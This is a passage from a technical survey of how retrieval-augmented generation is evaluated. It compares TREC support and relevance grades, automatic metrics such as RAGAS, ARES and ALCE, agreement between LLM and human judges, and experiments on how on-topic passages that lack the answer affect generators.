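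Giving partial support half weight is also a choice. Two partially supported sentences score the same as one with full support and one with none, though a reader may find it harder to spot an unsupported clause inside a mostly sound sentence. Lawrie and colleagues give no credit for partial support in RAGTIME, because nobody recorded which part of the sentence lacked support. They also require every cited document to support the whole sentence on its own, which rules out answers derived by combining documents. A system that cites P3 and P4 together for 1931, which is the honest way to cite them, gets at most half credit in the RAG track and none in RAGTIME.

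An example in the 2025 overview shows that a highly relevant document may not support every sentence that cites it. The document on scholarships, integration and business has the top relevance grade of 4 and is cited for three answer sentences. It fully supports the statement that the societal impact of sport includes pay, inclusion, culture and business. It partly supports a sentence about the continuing influence of Jackie Robinson, who broke baseball's colour bar, and does not support a sentence about how COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorship.

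### The missing grade for passages that are on topic

The published definition of "No Support" is flawed because it combines two different conditions, that the cited passage is "completely irrelevant" and that it supports no part of the sentence. If a system writes "The Millbrook bridge opened in 1931" and cites P1, the passage is about the same bridge, so it is hardly irrelevant, but it contains nothing about the date. Partial support requires the passage to back some of the sentence, and P1 backs only the existence of the bridge. A judge who followed the definitions literally would have no clear grade to give.

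Reading "irrelevant" as "irrelevant to the sentence" instead of "irrelevant to the question" would resolve the COVID-19 example, where a document that is highly relevant to the narrative has no bearing on one sentence. It would not resolve P1, which is about the same subject as the sentence.

Thakur and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4o leaves out the words "completely irrelevant". It tells the model to choose "No Support" whenever the citation supports no part of the statement, and it suggests the same "according to" test that Rashkin and colleagues use. So the published definitions for people and for the model differ on passages that are on topic but support no part of the statement.

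Among 6,742 pairs that people graded from scratch, the human judges chose "No Support" for 2,338 and GPT-4o chose it for 1,211. If the judges had taken the extra words literally, they should have chosen it less often than the model. In one pair, the sentence says that Taylor Swift became less naive and more discerning about relationships as she matured. The cited passage is about one of her relationships and quotes a source who calls her "way less naive". The human judge chose "No Support" and GPT-4o chose "Partial Support". The judge can't have thought the passage was completely irrelevant. NIST trained its judges before they started, so they probably understood the grade in the sensible way, but a research group that uses the written definitions without the training might take them literally.

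TREC's BioGen track, in which systems answer medical questions and cite abstracts from the PubMed database, has the grade that the RAG track lacks. TREC's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs*, written for the 2024 track, give annotators four labels for a statement and a cited document:

- Supports: at least one sentence in the document agrees with the statement.
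- Contradicts: at least one sentence disagrees with it.
- Neutral: the document is on topic but has nothing to confirm or refute the statement.
- Not relevant: the document isn't relevant to the sentence.

P1 is plainly "Neutral". The "Contradicts" label is also useful. A passage that dates the bridge to 1935 is highly relevant to a sentence that dates it to 1931, but contradicts it. The RAG track would give that passage the same support grade as an unrelated one.

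For one of the 2025 tasks, experts used these labels and a "partially supporting" one. The organisers also compute relevance and support separately from the same labels (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*). A cited document counts as relevant if it supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the statement, but the citation support rate counts only the documents that support it. Suppose an answer has four citations, of which one is supporting, one contradicting, one neutral and one not relevant. Its relevance precision is 3/4, and its citation support rate is 1/4. With these labels, a developer can tell whether a system retrieved the wrong documents or retrieved reasonable ones and misused them.

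### Separate labels for relevance and stance

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* goes furthest in separating the two judgements. Its dataset, DRUID, contains 5,490 claim-evidence pairs, with claims from seven fact-checking sources. For each claim, the researchers took the fact-checker's summary, then searched Google and Bing, reranked the paragraphs from the results and kept the best. Two annotators labelled each pair.

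Evidence received a yes-or-no label for relevance and one of six labels for stance. It can support the claim or refute it. If it isn't enough to do either, it can lean towards support, lean towards refutation, be neutral or contradict itself.

Two commercial search engines and a strong commercial reranker from 2024 returned mostly relevant evidence, but about half of it had no clear stance or was insufficient to settle the claim. That share would probably be smaller for simple factual questions, such as when a bridge was built, because fact-checkers choose disputed claims, and evidence on those is often partial or hedged.

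DRUID's label for insufficient evidence that leans towards support differs from TREC's "Partial Support". The TREC grade applies when a passage supports one part of a sentence but doesn't address another, while the DRUID label applies when the evidence bears on the whole claim but doesn't establish it. For example, a company's good quarterly report would lean towards supporting the claim that its share price will rise. The RAG track's scale has no grade for weak evidence of this kind, so a judge would have to choose between "Partial Support", which overstates it, and "No Support".

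### Automatic measures

Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic scores. Two well-known tools from 2023, RAGAS and ARES, score the retrieved passages and the answer separately. Both call their passage score "context relevance", but this score is closer to answer support than to topical relevance. Self-RAG, from the same year, has the generator itself label relevance and support separately.

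*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) prompts GPT-3.5 to pick out the sentences in the retrieved text that could help answer the question. Context relevance is the number of those sentences divided by the total number of sentences in the text. If nothing in the text helps, the model returns "Insufficient Information", and a context made up of passages like P1 should score zero.

Above zero, the context relevance score mostly measures how little padding the retrieved text contains. If the retriever returns P2 as a single sentence, the score is 1. TREC's passages are ten sentences long, and if one sentence gives the year and the others describe the arches, the score is 0.1, though the support is just as complete. Es and colleagues meant to penalize padding, because long contexts cost more and models often miss information in the middle of them. They also found context relevance the hardest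 of their measures to automate, as the model had trouble picking out the crucial sentences from longer texts.

Their measure for the answer is faithfulness, the share of its statements that can be inferred from the context. The model splits the answer into short statements and judges each one. If the context is P1 and the answer is "The bridge opened in 1931 and has three stone arches", one of the two statements passes, so the score is 0.5. The model checks each statement against the whole context, so an answer of 1931 derived from P3 and P4 can pass, which is impossible under the RAG track's rule of one passage per sentence.

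Like citation support, faithfulness doesn't depend on the question. RAGAS therefore has a third score, answer relevance. To compute it, a model writes questions that the answer would fit, and RAGAS measures how similar they are to the real question.

*ragR* (2026), an R package with metrics based on RAGAS, keeps faithfulness and answer relevance but replaces context relevance with two scores, context precision and context recall. It stores a reference answer for each question, whereas the original RAGAS was designed to work without one.

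*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) uses trained classifiers instead of prompts. It has the language model FLAN-T5 XXL write questions and answers from a collection's passages, then uses these questions and answers to train three small models that each give a yes or no. One checks whether a passage is relevant for answering the question, one whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and one whether the answer is relevant to the question and the passage. ARES then uses about 150 or more examples labelled by people to correct statistically for the classifiers' errors.

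What such a classifier counts as relevant depends on its negative examples. For context relevance, half of these are random passages from the collection, which train it to recognise the topic. The other half come from the same document as the right passage or, if that isn't possible, are the passages most similar to it. These are on topic but usually lack the answer, so they train it to judge something much closer to answer support. This can cause errors when an answer needs several passages. If P2, P3 and P4 all came from one article on Millbrook and the question was written from P2, ARES could pick P3 and P4 as negatives, and the classifier would learn to reject two passages that together give the same answer.

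ALCE, a benchmark from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), scores citations with an entailment model. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) identifies the model as TRUE, which has 11 billion parameters. Citation recall is the share of answer sentences that follow from their cited passages combined. Citation precision is the share of citations that help. A citation doesn't help if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages still support the sentence without it.

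A system that cites P3 and P4 for "The Millbrook bridge opened in 1931" gets full recall and precision under ALCE if the entailment model can add four to 1927, because the inference needs both passages. If the system cites P2 and P3 instead, recall is still full, but precision falls to 1/2 because P3 is unnecessary. This rule is close to Cooper's requirement that a premise set be minimal. It is stricter in one way, because Cooper would still count P3 as relevant as long as P4 was somewhere in the collection.

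ALCE calls a superfluous citation such as P3 "irrelevant", although P3 is on topic and true. The label is also often wrong. Human annotators accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE flagged as irrelevant, and the ALCE paper attributes this to the entailment model, which can't detect partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives an example in which one citation supports both claims in a sentence and another supports only the second claim. ALCE marks the latter citation as redundant, though most readers would find it reasonable. *ALiiCE* splits the sentence into claims before checking the citations, as RAGAS does for faithfulness.

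### The Millbrook passages on five scales

The table applies the human and model scales to the four passages, each treated as a single sentence. The relevance grades are for the question "When did the Millbrook bridge open?" The other labels are for the sentence "The Millbrook bridge opened in 1931" with the given passage as its only citation. Where two grades appear, careful judges could differ.

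| Passage | UMBRELA (0–3) | 2025 RAG track (0–4) | RAG track support | BioGen | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: three stone arches | 1 | 1 | None, despite the wording | Neutral | Relevant, insufficient (neutral) |
| P2: opened in 1931 | 3 | 2 | Full | Supports | Relevant, supports |
| P3: four years after the tunnel | 1 or 2 | 1 | None or partial | Neutral | Relevant, insufficient (neutral) |
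| P4: tunnel opened in 1927 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | None | Neutral or not relevant | Relevant, insufficient (neutral) |

All five scales rank P2 highest, and none reliably separates P3 from P1, because the judge sees one passage at a time. P4 ranks lowest because it also scores lower on topic. ALCE's citation recall and RAGAS's faithfulness assess P3 and P4 together, but only once there is an answer to check.

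## How far human and model judges agree on the grades

In April 2025, Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's support grades with those of NIST's trained judges on 45 submissions to the TREC 2024 RAG track. The comparison covers 36 topics and 10,907 pairs, each made up of an answer sentence and a passage it cites. For 22 topics (6,742 pairs), the judges graded from scratch. For the other 14 (4,165 pairs), they saw GPT-4o's grade first and could change it.

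The human judges and the model gave the same grade to 56% of the pairs graded from scratch, and to 72% of the pairs where the judges started from the model's grade and could change it. The 72% is weaker evidence of agreement, because a judge in doubt can leave the model's grade in place. Still, the 45 submissions ranked in much the same order under both sets of grades.

| From-scratch pairs | Full support | Partial support | No support |
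|---|---|---|---|
| NIST judges | 2,752 | 1,652 | 2,338 |
| GPT-4o | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 |

### Kappa and tau

Two graders who pick grades at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of grades but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

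In the from-scratch pairs, the human judges chose full support 41% of the time and GPT-4o 46%, so by chance both would choose it for 0.41 × 0.46 = 19% of the pairs. The same calculation gives 9% for partial support and 6% for no support. These add up to an expected chance agreement $p_e$ of 0.34, so kappa is (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.33, which researchers usually call "fair". For the edited grades, kappa is 0.57.

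Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the share of pairs they put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. If people rank three systems A, B, C and a model ranks them B, A, C, the rankings agree on two of the three pairs and tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Thakur and colleagues found a tau above 0.79 for both weighted precision and weighted recall, so the human judges and GPT-4o disagreed about which system was better in roughly one pair out of ten.

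A judge can misgrade many individual passages and still rank systems well, because each submission's score averages about 150 graded citations, so random errors mostly cancel. Errors in one direction don't cancel, but they leave the order unchanged if they raise every system's score by a similar amount. GPT-4o's grades roughly fit this pattern. With the track's weights, the from-scratch pairs average 0.53 when people grade them and 0.64 when GPT-4o does.

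### Topic match in the support grade

GPT-4o gave a higher grade than the human judges on about 31% of the from-scratch pairs and a lower grade on about 13%. The table, calculated from the published counts and match rates, breaks down the human judges' grades by the grade GPT-4o gave.

| GPT-4o's grade | Judge: full | Judge: partial | Judge: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 21% | 13% |
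| Partial support | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| No support | 8% | 15% | 76% |

When GPT-4o chose partial support, the human judge most often chose none. Thakur and colleagues read some of the disagreements and found that one cause was GPT-4o mistaking relevance for support. It sometimes chose partial support because the passage shared the sentence's theme, although the passage backed nothing the sentence said. A related mistake was to treat similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as the same.

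In the Millbrook case, a grader making this mistake would give P1, which is about the three stone arches, half credit for supporting "The Millbrook bridge opened in 1931" because both are about the bridge. A system that attached an on-topic passage to every sentence should get a weighted precision of 0 if none of the passages supported their sentences, but a judge that always made this mistake would give it 0.5.

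This also affects research on whether better relevance brings better support. If the support judge gives credit for matching the topic, relevance and support will appear to rise together even where they don't, and a retriever trained to find answers will seem a smaller improvement over one that only matches topics. Thakur and colleagues didn't count how often the judge made this mistake, so the size of the effect is unknown. The mistake can't explain all the pairs in the middle row, because the human judges were wrong in some of those disagreements.

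### Who was right when they disagreed?

One answer sentence in the study says that Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage says so too, but the judge graded the sentence "no support". Judges sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also occasionally graded a sentence "full support" when the passage didn't back it, perhaps because they relied on prior knowledge.

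To find out whether the human or the model judge was right more often, Thakur and colleagues sampled about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and had another person grade them from scratch.

| Disagreements from | Matched the NIST judge | Matched GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| From-scratch grading | 31% (kappa −0.03) | 51% (kappa 0.29) |
| Edited grading | 37% (kappa 0.07) | 52% (kappa 0.27) |

So GPT-4o is often not wrong when it disagrees with a NIST judge, and the 56% figure probably makes the model look worse than it is. The new judge's grades also suggest a limit on how well two people would agree. If the new judge had accepted every from-scratch grade on which GPT-4o and NIST already agreed, the new judge would have matched GPT-4o on roughly 78% of all pairs and the NIST judge on only about 70%.

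The sample can't be used to measure GPT-4o's overall accuracy. It contains only pairs that the two graders graded differently, which is why the kappas are so low, and nobody rechecked the pairs where they agreed and could both have been wrong. The recheck also relied on one extra person, who graded half of the sample as full support, while GPT-4o graded about half as partial support. Someone that generous would tend to side with the more generous grader, so the recheck doesn't settle whether GPT-4o's partial grades for on-topic passages were right.

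Thakur and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 405B grade the sample. It agreed well with GPT-4o (kappa 0.60 on the from-scratch pairs) but worse than chance with the human judges (−0.20). Agreement between two language models is therefore poor evidence that either is right, since they may share the same biases.

### Agreement on relevance

GPT-4o agrees with people about as much on relevance. When Upadhyay and colleagues tested the UMBRELA prompt on the TREC Deep Learning tracks of 2019 to 2023, kappa was 0.31 to 0.37 on the four grades and 0.42 to 0.50 when the grades were merged into relevant and non-relevant. GPT-4o matched about 75% of the 0s people gave and 50% of the 1s, but only about 30% of the 2s. Grade 2 is the lowest grade that requires some of the answer, so the model was least reliable just above the line between being on topic and supporting an answer. Tau between the system rankings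 from human and model grades was still 0.87 to 0.94.

Those grades had been public for years, and GPT-4o could have seen them in training. The 2024 RAG track used new queries from Bing. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared UMBRELA with NIST's judges on 77 runs (a run is one system's submitted results) and 27 topics. Tau was 0.89 for nDCG over the top 20 passages, but 0.55 when computed separately for each topic and then averaged. A sample of nine topics gave about 0.77, so good agreement depends on averaging over enough topics.

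Human judges were again stricter. Out of about 332 passages per topic, they graded 84 as 2 or 3, while UMBRELA gave those grades to 110. UMBRELA's leniency toward passages that are merely on topic doesn't explain all of the difference. For a question about what the Roman general Marius changed, one document described him without naming him, for example as a low-born Roman who came to command the army. UMBRELA graded it 3 and the human judge graded it 0. Both grades are defensible, since it is reasonable either to require that a passage identify its subject or to accept one whose subject can be inferred. The same disagreement would arise over P3 and P4.

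The 2024 study concluded that UMBRELA's grades can replace fully manual ones for comparing systems. But it had no second set of human grades, so it can't show whether UMBRELA differs from a NIST judge more than another person would.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, rejected that conclusion. Very weak systems are easy to tell apart from good ones, so including them raises tau. Among the best 20 systems, tau fell to 0.51, which means people and UMBRELA disagreed on the order of about one pair of systems in four. The system UMBRELA ranked first came fifth in the human ranking. Systems of similar quality always swap places more often, and Clarke and Dietz accept that with 27 topics some of these swaps may be noise. But researchers who claim an advance usually need to compare systems near the top.

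Their second objection is that a system can use the judge to rank its own results. Clarke's team deliberately submitted a run that pooled passages from 15 preliminary rankings and ordered them by GPT-4o's judgements. The run placed fifth on UMBRELA's grades and 28th on human grades. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team reranking its results with UMBRELA. Reranking improved scores based on human grades, so UMBRELA is a useful reranker. But it was no longer a reliable measure, because twelve systems scored above 0.95 on its grades and only 0.68 to 0.72 on human grades. The same problem would arise if a system checked its citations with the model that later graded them.

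Smaller models rely more on topic. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning data. The models graded 45% to 67% of passages too high, and kappa was between 0.09 and 0.24. Their confidence was almost as high for wrong grades as for right ones.

Yu and colleagues also added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and models had graded as non-relevant:

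- A sentence that answers the query without using any of its words. For "do goldfish grow", it says that "these orange cyprinids continue to increase in size" throughout their lives. Most models then gave a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3.
- A meaningless sentence that lists the query's words. Some models raised the grade anyway, and Gemma 3 4B raised it about as much as for the real answer.
- The query itself. Gemma gave most of these passages the top grade, though Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B mostly resisted.

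A passage that only repeats the question can get a higher grade than one that answers it in other words. This result comes from small models and may not hold for the strongest ones.

Model judges are sometimes stricter than human judges. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), Bing's GPT-4 judge labelled 44% of documents not relevant, compared with 33% for TREC's assessors. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) reported that, on an older TREC collection, GPT-3.5 agreed with people on 90% of the documents they had judged non-relevant but on only half of those they had judged relevant.

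In 2025 the RAG track made relevance judging a separate task. Upadhyay and colleagues compared 36 submitted sets of grades with NIST's and found that the best had "agreement fractions" of 0.30 to 0.34. The fraction seems to measure how often a submission and the judges put two passages in the same order, with ties counted separately. It is probably not the share of identical grades, because the track also computed it for sets of labels that weren't on the five-grade scale and describes counting pairwise agreements, ties and disagreements.

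Kappa, which compares the grades themselves, was also low. It was 0.21 for the best submission, which used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.10 for GPT-5. Another submission had a fraction of 0.32 and a kappa of 0.00. Even so, when the organisers scored the retrieval systems with grades from an ensemble of models, the top two systems were the same as with NIST's grades.

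### Support judges since GPT-4o

The 2025 track used GPT-OSS 120B as its support judge and compared it with NIST's judges on 17 narratives. Upadhyay and colleagues describe the agreement between the two rankings as high, but the model gave nearly every run a higher score than people did, often by 0.1 or more. The size of the increase also varied between runs, which can change their ranking. One run's weighted recall was 0.48 with NIST's grades and 0.79 with the model's, which moved it from 17th place to 6th.

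Clearer instructions help both people and models. In *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), native speakers checked 2,322 answer sentences in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi against the retrieved passages. The annotators agreed poorly in early pilots. Once they had a flow chart to follow and a "challenging to determine" label, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, reached 0.70 to 0.88 depending on the language, though this was measured on only ten questions per language.

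GPT-4o mini, given just the task, had a balanced accuracy of 59.7%. This measure averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences, so guessing gives 50%. Adding the annotation guidelines raised it to 71.6%, and the best result from any model was 72.6%, by Qwen 2.5 32B. Those are weak results for a test that left out the sentences people had found hard to decide. (MEMERAG also has "relevance" grades, but they concern whether the answer addresses the question, not whether a passage does.)

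Results from 2026 are mostly better, though the tasks differ a lot. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 70 pairs, each made up of a clinical claim and a quote cited for it. The model agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.81 compared with 0.85. Whenever the model and a person differed, the model gave the lower grade.

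This test was easier than TREC's. Judges had little to overlook in a short quote, and the researchers chose 30 pairs the model had called fully supported, 30 partially supported and only 10 neither. The sample therefore provides little evidence about passages that match the topic but support nothing.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) graded claims only as supported or not. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between a model and a legal expert on citations in Chinese legal reports, but that average also includes agreement on whether the cited source exists and whether it applies to the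 case.

A benchmark's rules can also make its support score depend partly on topic. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of long answers to computer science questions, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, explain that the judge can award half credit when only a cited source's title is available. A title shows what a source is about, but rarely whether it supports a particular claim. They also compared the benchmark's overall scores with experts' rankings of the same reports. Tau was only 0.25 for individual reports and higher for whole systems, but the experts agreed with one another only 55% of the time.

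Scoring relevance and support separately can show when a passage's topic is influencing its support score. A grader can then record that P1 is about the bridge without counting it as support for the date. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) had people and GPT-5.4 score the same citations from 1 to 5, once for support and once for relevance. The most common disagreement was between a 1 and a 2, which disappears when both scores count as "no support".

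### What the grades are good enough for

The evidence supports using a model judge to compare systems that differ clearly, on a test that covers a few dozen questions. It doesn't support using one to choose between systems that perform similarly, or to score a system that uses the same judge internally, so people should grade at least a sample in those cases.

Readers also shouldn't treat a model's support score as an absolute figure. If a model judges that 64% of a system's citations hold up, human judges might find that only 53% do. A developer who needs the actual support rate, not just a ranking of systems, can grade a few hundred pairs by hand and use them to correct the model's average, as ARES does with its classifiers.

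Grading errors matter more when a developer uses grades for single passages, because averaging can't hide them. The developer may want to filter passages before they reach the generator, or to label them as training examples for a reranker. GPT-4o's "no support" grades were fairly reliable, since human judges agreed with 76% of them, but GPT-4o gave that grade to only about 40% of the pairs the judges had rejected. A filter that relied on it would let most unsupported pairs through.

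Merging partial support with no support is an easy way to improve agreement. On the from-scratch pairs, it raises kappa from 0.33 to 0.47, while merging partial with full support raises it only to 0.37. It also removes the half credit that passages were getting merely for being on topic. However, passages that support half of a sentence lose their credit too, and those may be the ones that matter for questions that need several passages. The newer judges may make this merging unnecessary, but they need to be tested on many passages like P1.

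## Experiments that vary whether on-topic passages contain the answer

Researchers can test whether support matters to a generator by keeping the question the same and replacing on-topic passages that contain the answer with on-topic passages that don't. If accuracy drops, a lack of topical relevance can't be the cause. Researchers have run such experiments since 2023 and have consistently found a large drop. It is less clear how much of the drop remains with a better prompt or a newer model.

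### On-topic passages without the answer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, tested five language models from 2022 and 2023 on Natural Questions. Each prompt held ten Wikipedia passages, and the instructions let the model use them or rely on its own knowledge. A retriever ranked the passages for each question, and the researchers compared five sets:

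- With the answer: the highest-ranked passages in the top 100 that contain a correct answer.
- Retrieved: the retriever's ordinary results.
- Highly related: the highest-ranked passages in the top 100 that lack the answer.
- Weakly related: other passages from the top 100 that lack the answer, picked at random.
- Random: passages from anywhere in Wikipedia that lack the answer.

The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched a correct one.

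| Model | No passages | With the answer | Retrieved | Highly related | Weakly related | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 21.6 | 24.4 | 34.4 |
| ChatGPT | 33.4 | 50.0 | 39.4 | 16.2 | 18.4 | 24.8 |
| Davinci-003 | 27.2 | 50.6 | 39.0 | 10.2 | 11.8 | 23.0 |
| Llama 2 | 16.6 | 48.6 | 33.4 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| Mistral | 11.2 | 47.8 | 35.2 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 12.4 |

GPT-4 scored 53.6% when the passages contained the answer, 34.6% with no passages, and 21.6% with closely related passages that lacked the answer. The other four models show the same pattern. Random passages lowered scores less than related ones, and GPT-4 scored almost the same with them as with none.

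Ren and colleagues also asked each model, before it answered, whether it could answer the question. Davinci-003 replied no for 15.8% of questions when the passages contained the answer, 18.0% when they were highly related but lacked it, and 88.4% when they were random. Its response therefore depended almost entirely on whether the passages were on topic. GPT-4 detected the missing answer more often, replying no for 15.6%, 39.2% and 71.4% of questions in the same three conditions.

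These conditions are harsher than ordinary retrieval, since a working retriever rarely returns ten passages that all lack the answer. Sorting passages by whether they contain the answer also ignores whether the answer can be derived from them, so P3 and P4 would both have counted as answerless.

### Adding passages to one that has the answer

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) made the answer available in every prompt by including the gold passage, which is the Wikipedia passage that Natural Questions gives as the source of the answer. They then added either distracting passages, which were the retriever's top results without the answer, or random ones. They tested four small models (Llama 2 7B, Falcon 7B, MPT 7B and Phi-2) on 10,000 questions. They compressed the models to save memory and limited output to 15 tokens. An answer counted as correct if it contained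 a reference answer.

The table gives Llama 2's accuracy in percent.

| Passages added | Distracting, gold next to question | Random, gold next to question | Distracting, gold in the middle | Random, gold in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 | – | – |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 | 28.6 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 37.2 | 55.8 | 21.8 | 36.8 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 | 18.0 | 29.8 |

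A single distracting passage lowered Llama 2's score by about 14 points. With 18 distracting passages, the model scored 37.8% when the gold passage came right before the question and 18.0% when it was in the middle. At every position and number of passages tested, Llama 2 scored lower with distracting passages than with random ones.

The most noted result was that random passages sometimes improved accuracy. With 14 of them, Llama 2 scored 58.6%, slightly above its score with the gold passage alone, and MPT improved from 21.5% to about 29% with four or more. Cuconasu and colleagues also added random passages to ordinary retrieval results, which might not contain the answer. With four retrieved passages, this raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a gain of about seven percentage points, or the paper's headline 35% in relative terms. Adding strings of random words also improved accuracy.

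One of their examples asks who owned the Millennium Falcon, the spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. The gold passage says that Solo won it from Lando Calrissian in a card game. Given only that passage, the model answered "Han Solo". When passages about a novelist and the history of Android were placed before the gold passage, the model answered correctly. There was no obvious reason for irrelevant text to help the model read a sentence, so the result was a reason to suspect the set-up.

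### The prompt's share of the effect

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and got nearly the same numbers. They then changed the set-up one step at a time. The original prompt required an answer of at most five tokens, instructed the model to write "NO-RES" if no passage had the answer, and was given to chat models without the conversational format used in their training. The new version used that format, dropped the length limit and the "NO-RES" instruction, and allowed 100 tokens of output.

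| Model | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, gold + 14 random | New prompt, gold only | New prompt, gold + 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Llama 3's large gain from random passages under the original prompt was an artefact. Given only the gold passage, the model mostly wrote placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a request to extract the answer. The effect persisted at higher numerical precision, so compression wasn't the cause. The new prompt removed the problem, and random passages then lowered all five models' scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Under a differently worded prompt, Qwen 2.5 still gained about two points from random passages, but no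 other model showed a clear gain.

Switching prompts raised Llama 2's accuracy with the gold passage alone by about 20 points, more than a single distracting passage had lowered it. So the penalties reported in *The Power of Noise* may also be too large or too small. Mazuryk and colleagues tested distracting passages only with the original prompt, so their work doesn't show how much these passages lower accuracy with the new one.

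### What makes a passage distracting

A 2025 experiment helps with that question because its models started from a much higher baseline. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, score irrelevant passages in the same way as Trappolini and colleagues, by how likely a model is to answer when it should decline. They tell the model to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer, so the distracting effect of a passage *p* for a question *q* is:

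$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

If a model that sees only P4 declines to answer with a probability of 0.3, P4 has a distracting effect of 0.7. But a model that already knows the bridge opened in 1931 might ignore the instruction and give the right year, and P4 would still score as distracting. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score only to compare passages for the same question.

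They took some passages from a retriever, with and without a reranker, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others. They excluded any passage that contained the answer or, according to an entailment model, implied it. The written passages were of four kinds, shown here with Millbrook examples:

- Related topic: "The Millbrook bridge has three stone arches."
- Hypothetical: "Had the council approved the first design, the bridge would have opened in 1925."
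- Negation: "It is a common misconception that the Millbrook bridge opened in 1927."
- Modal statement: "The Millbrook bridge may have opened in 1927."

Of these, modal statements distracted Llama 3.1 8B the most on average and related-topic passages the least. A passage that is only about the right subject doesn't mislead a model much. The other three kinds also contain something that could pass for an answer.

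Amiraz and colleagues then paired the gold passage with a weak distractor (a score below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8) in both orders and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions for four of their seven models.

| Model | Gold only | Gold + weak distractor | Gold + hard distractor | Points lost to the hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
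| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

A hard distractor lowered the seven models' scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The 70-billion-parameter model lost the least, but only 0.8 points less than the 8-billion-parameter model, so size helped surprisingly little. Largely the same passages distracted the different models, which suggests that distraction depends a lot on the passage.

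One exception is a question asking which film features the song "On the Road Again", for which a written passage describes the song's link to *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception. Falcon 3 3B had a score of 1.00 for this passage, meaning it was certain to answer from it, and it still gave the wrong film when the prompt also included the gold passage. Llama 3.3 70B had a score of 0.04 for the same passage.

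Training can also reduce distraction. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on prompts full of hard distractors, and it reached 74.5% accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, compared with 67.6% after training on ordinary retrieved passages. Most of the gain came from questions whose passages lacked the answer, where the model had to rely on memory. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, and on Natural Questions it became slightly worse at questions whose passages did contain the answer.

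### Judging the whole set of passages

All the experiments so far label passages one at a time, but an answer can depend on several. Joren and colleagues instead label the whole set as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question. They used a model to label the sets and checked its labels against 115 cases labelled by people. They deliberately made these cases hard, for example by adding text that names the person in the question but doesn't answer it.

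| Method | Needs the correct answer? | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example | No | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
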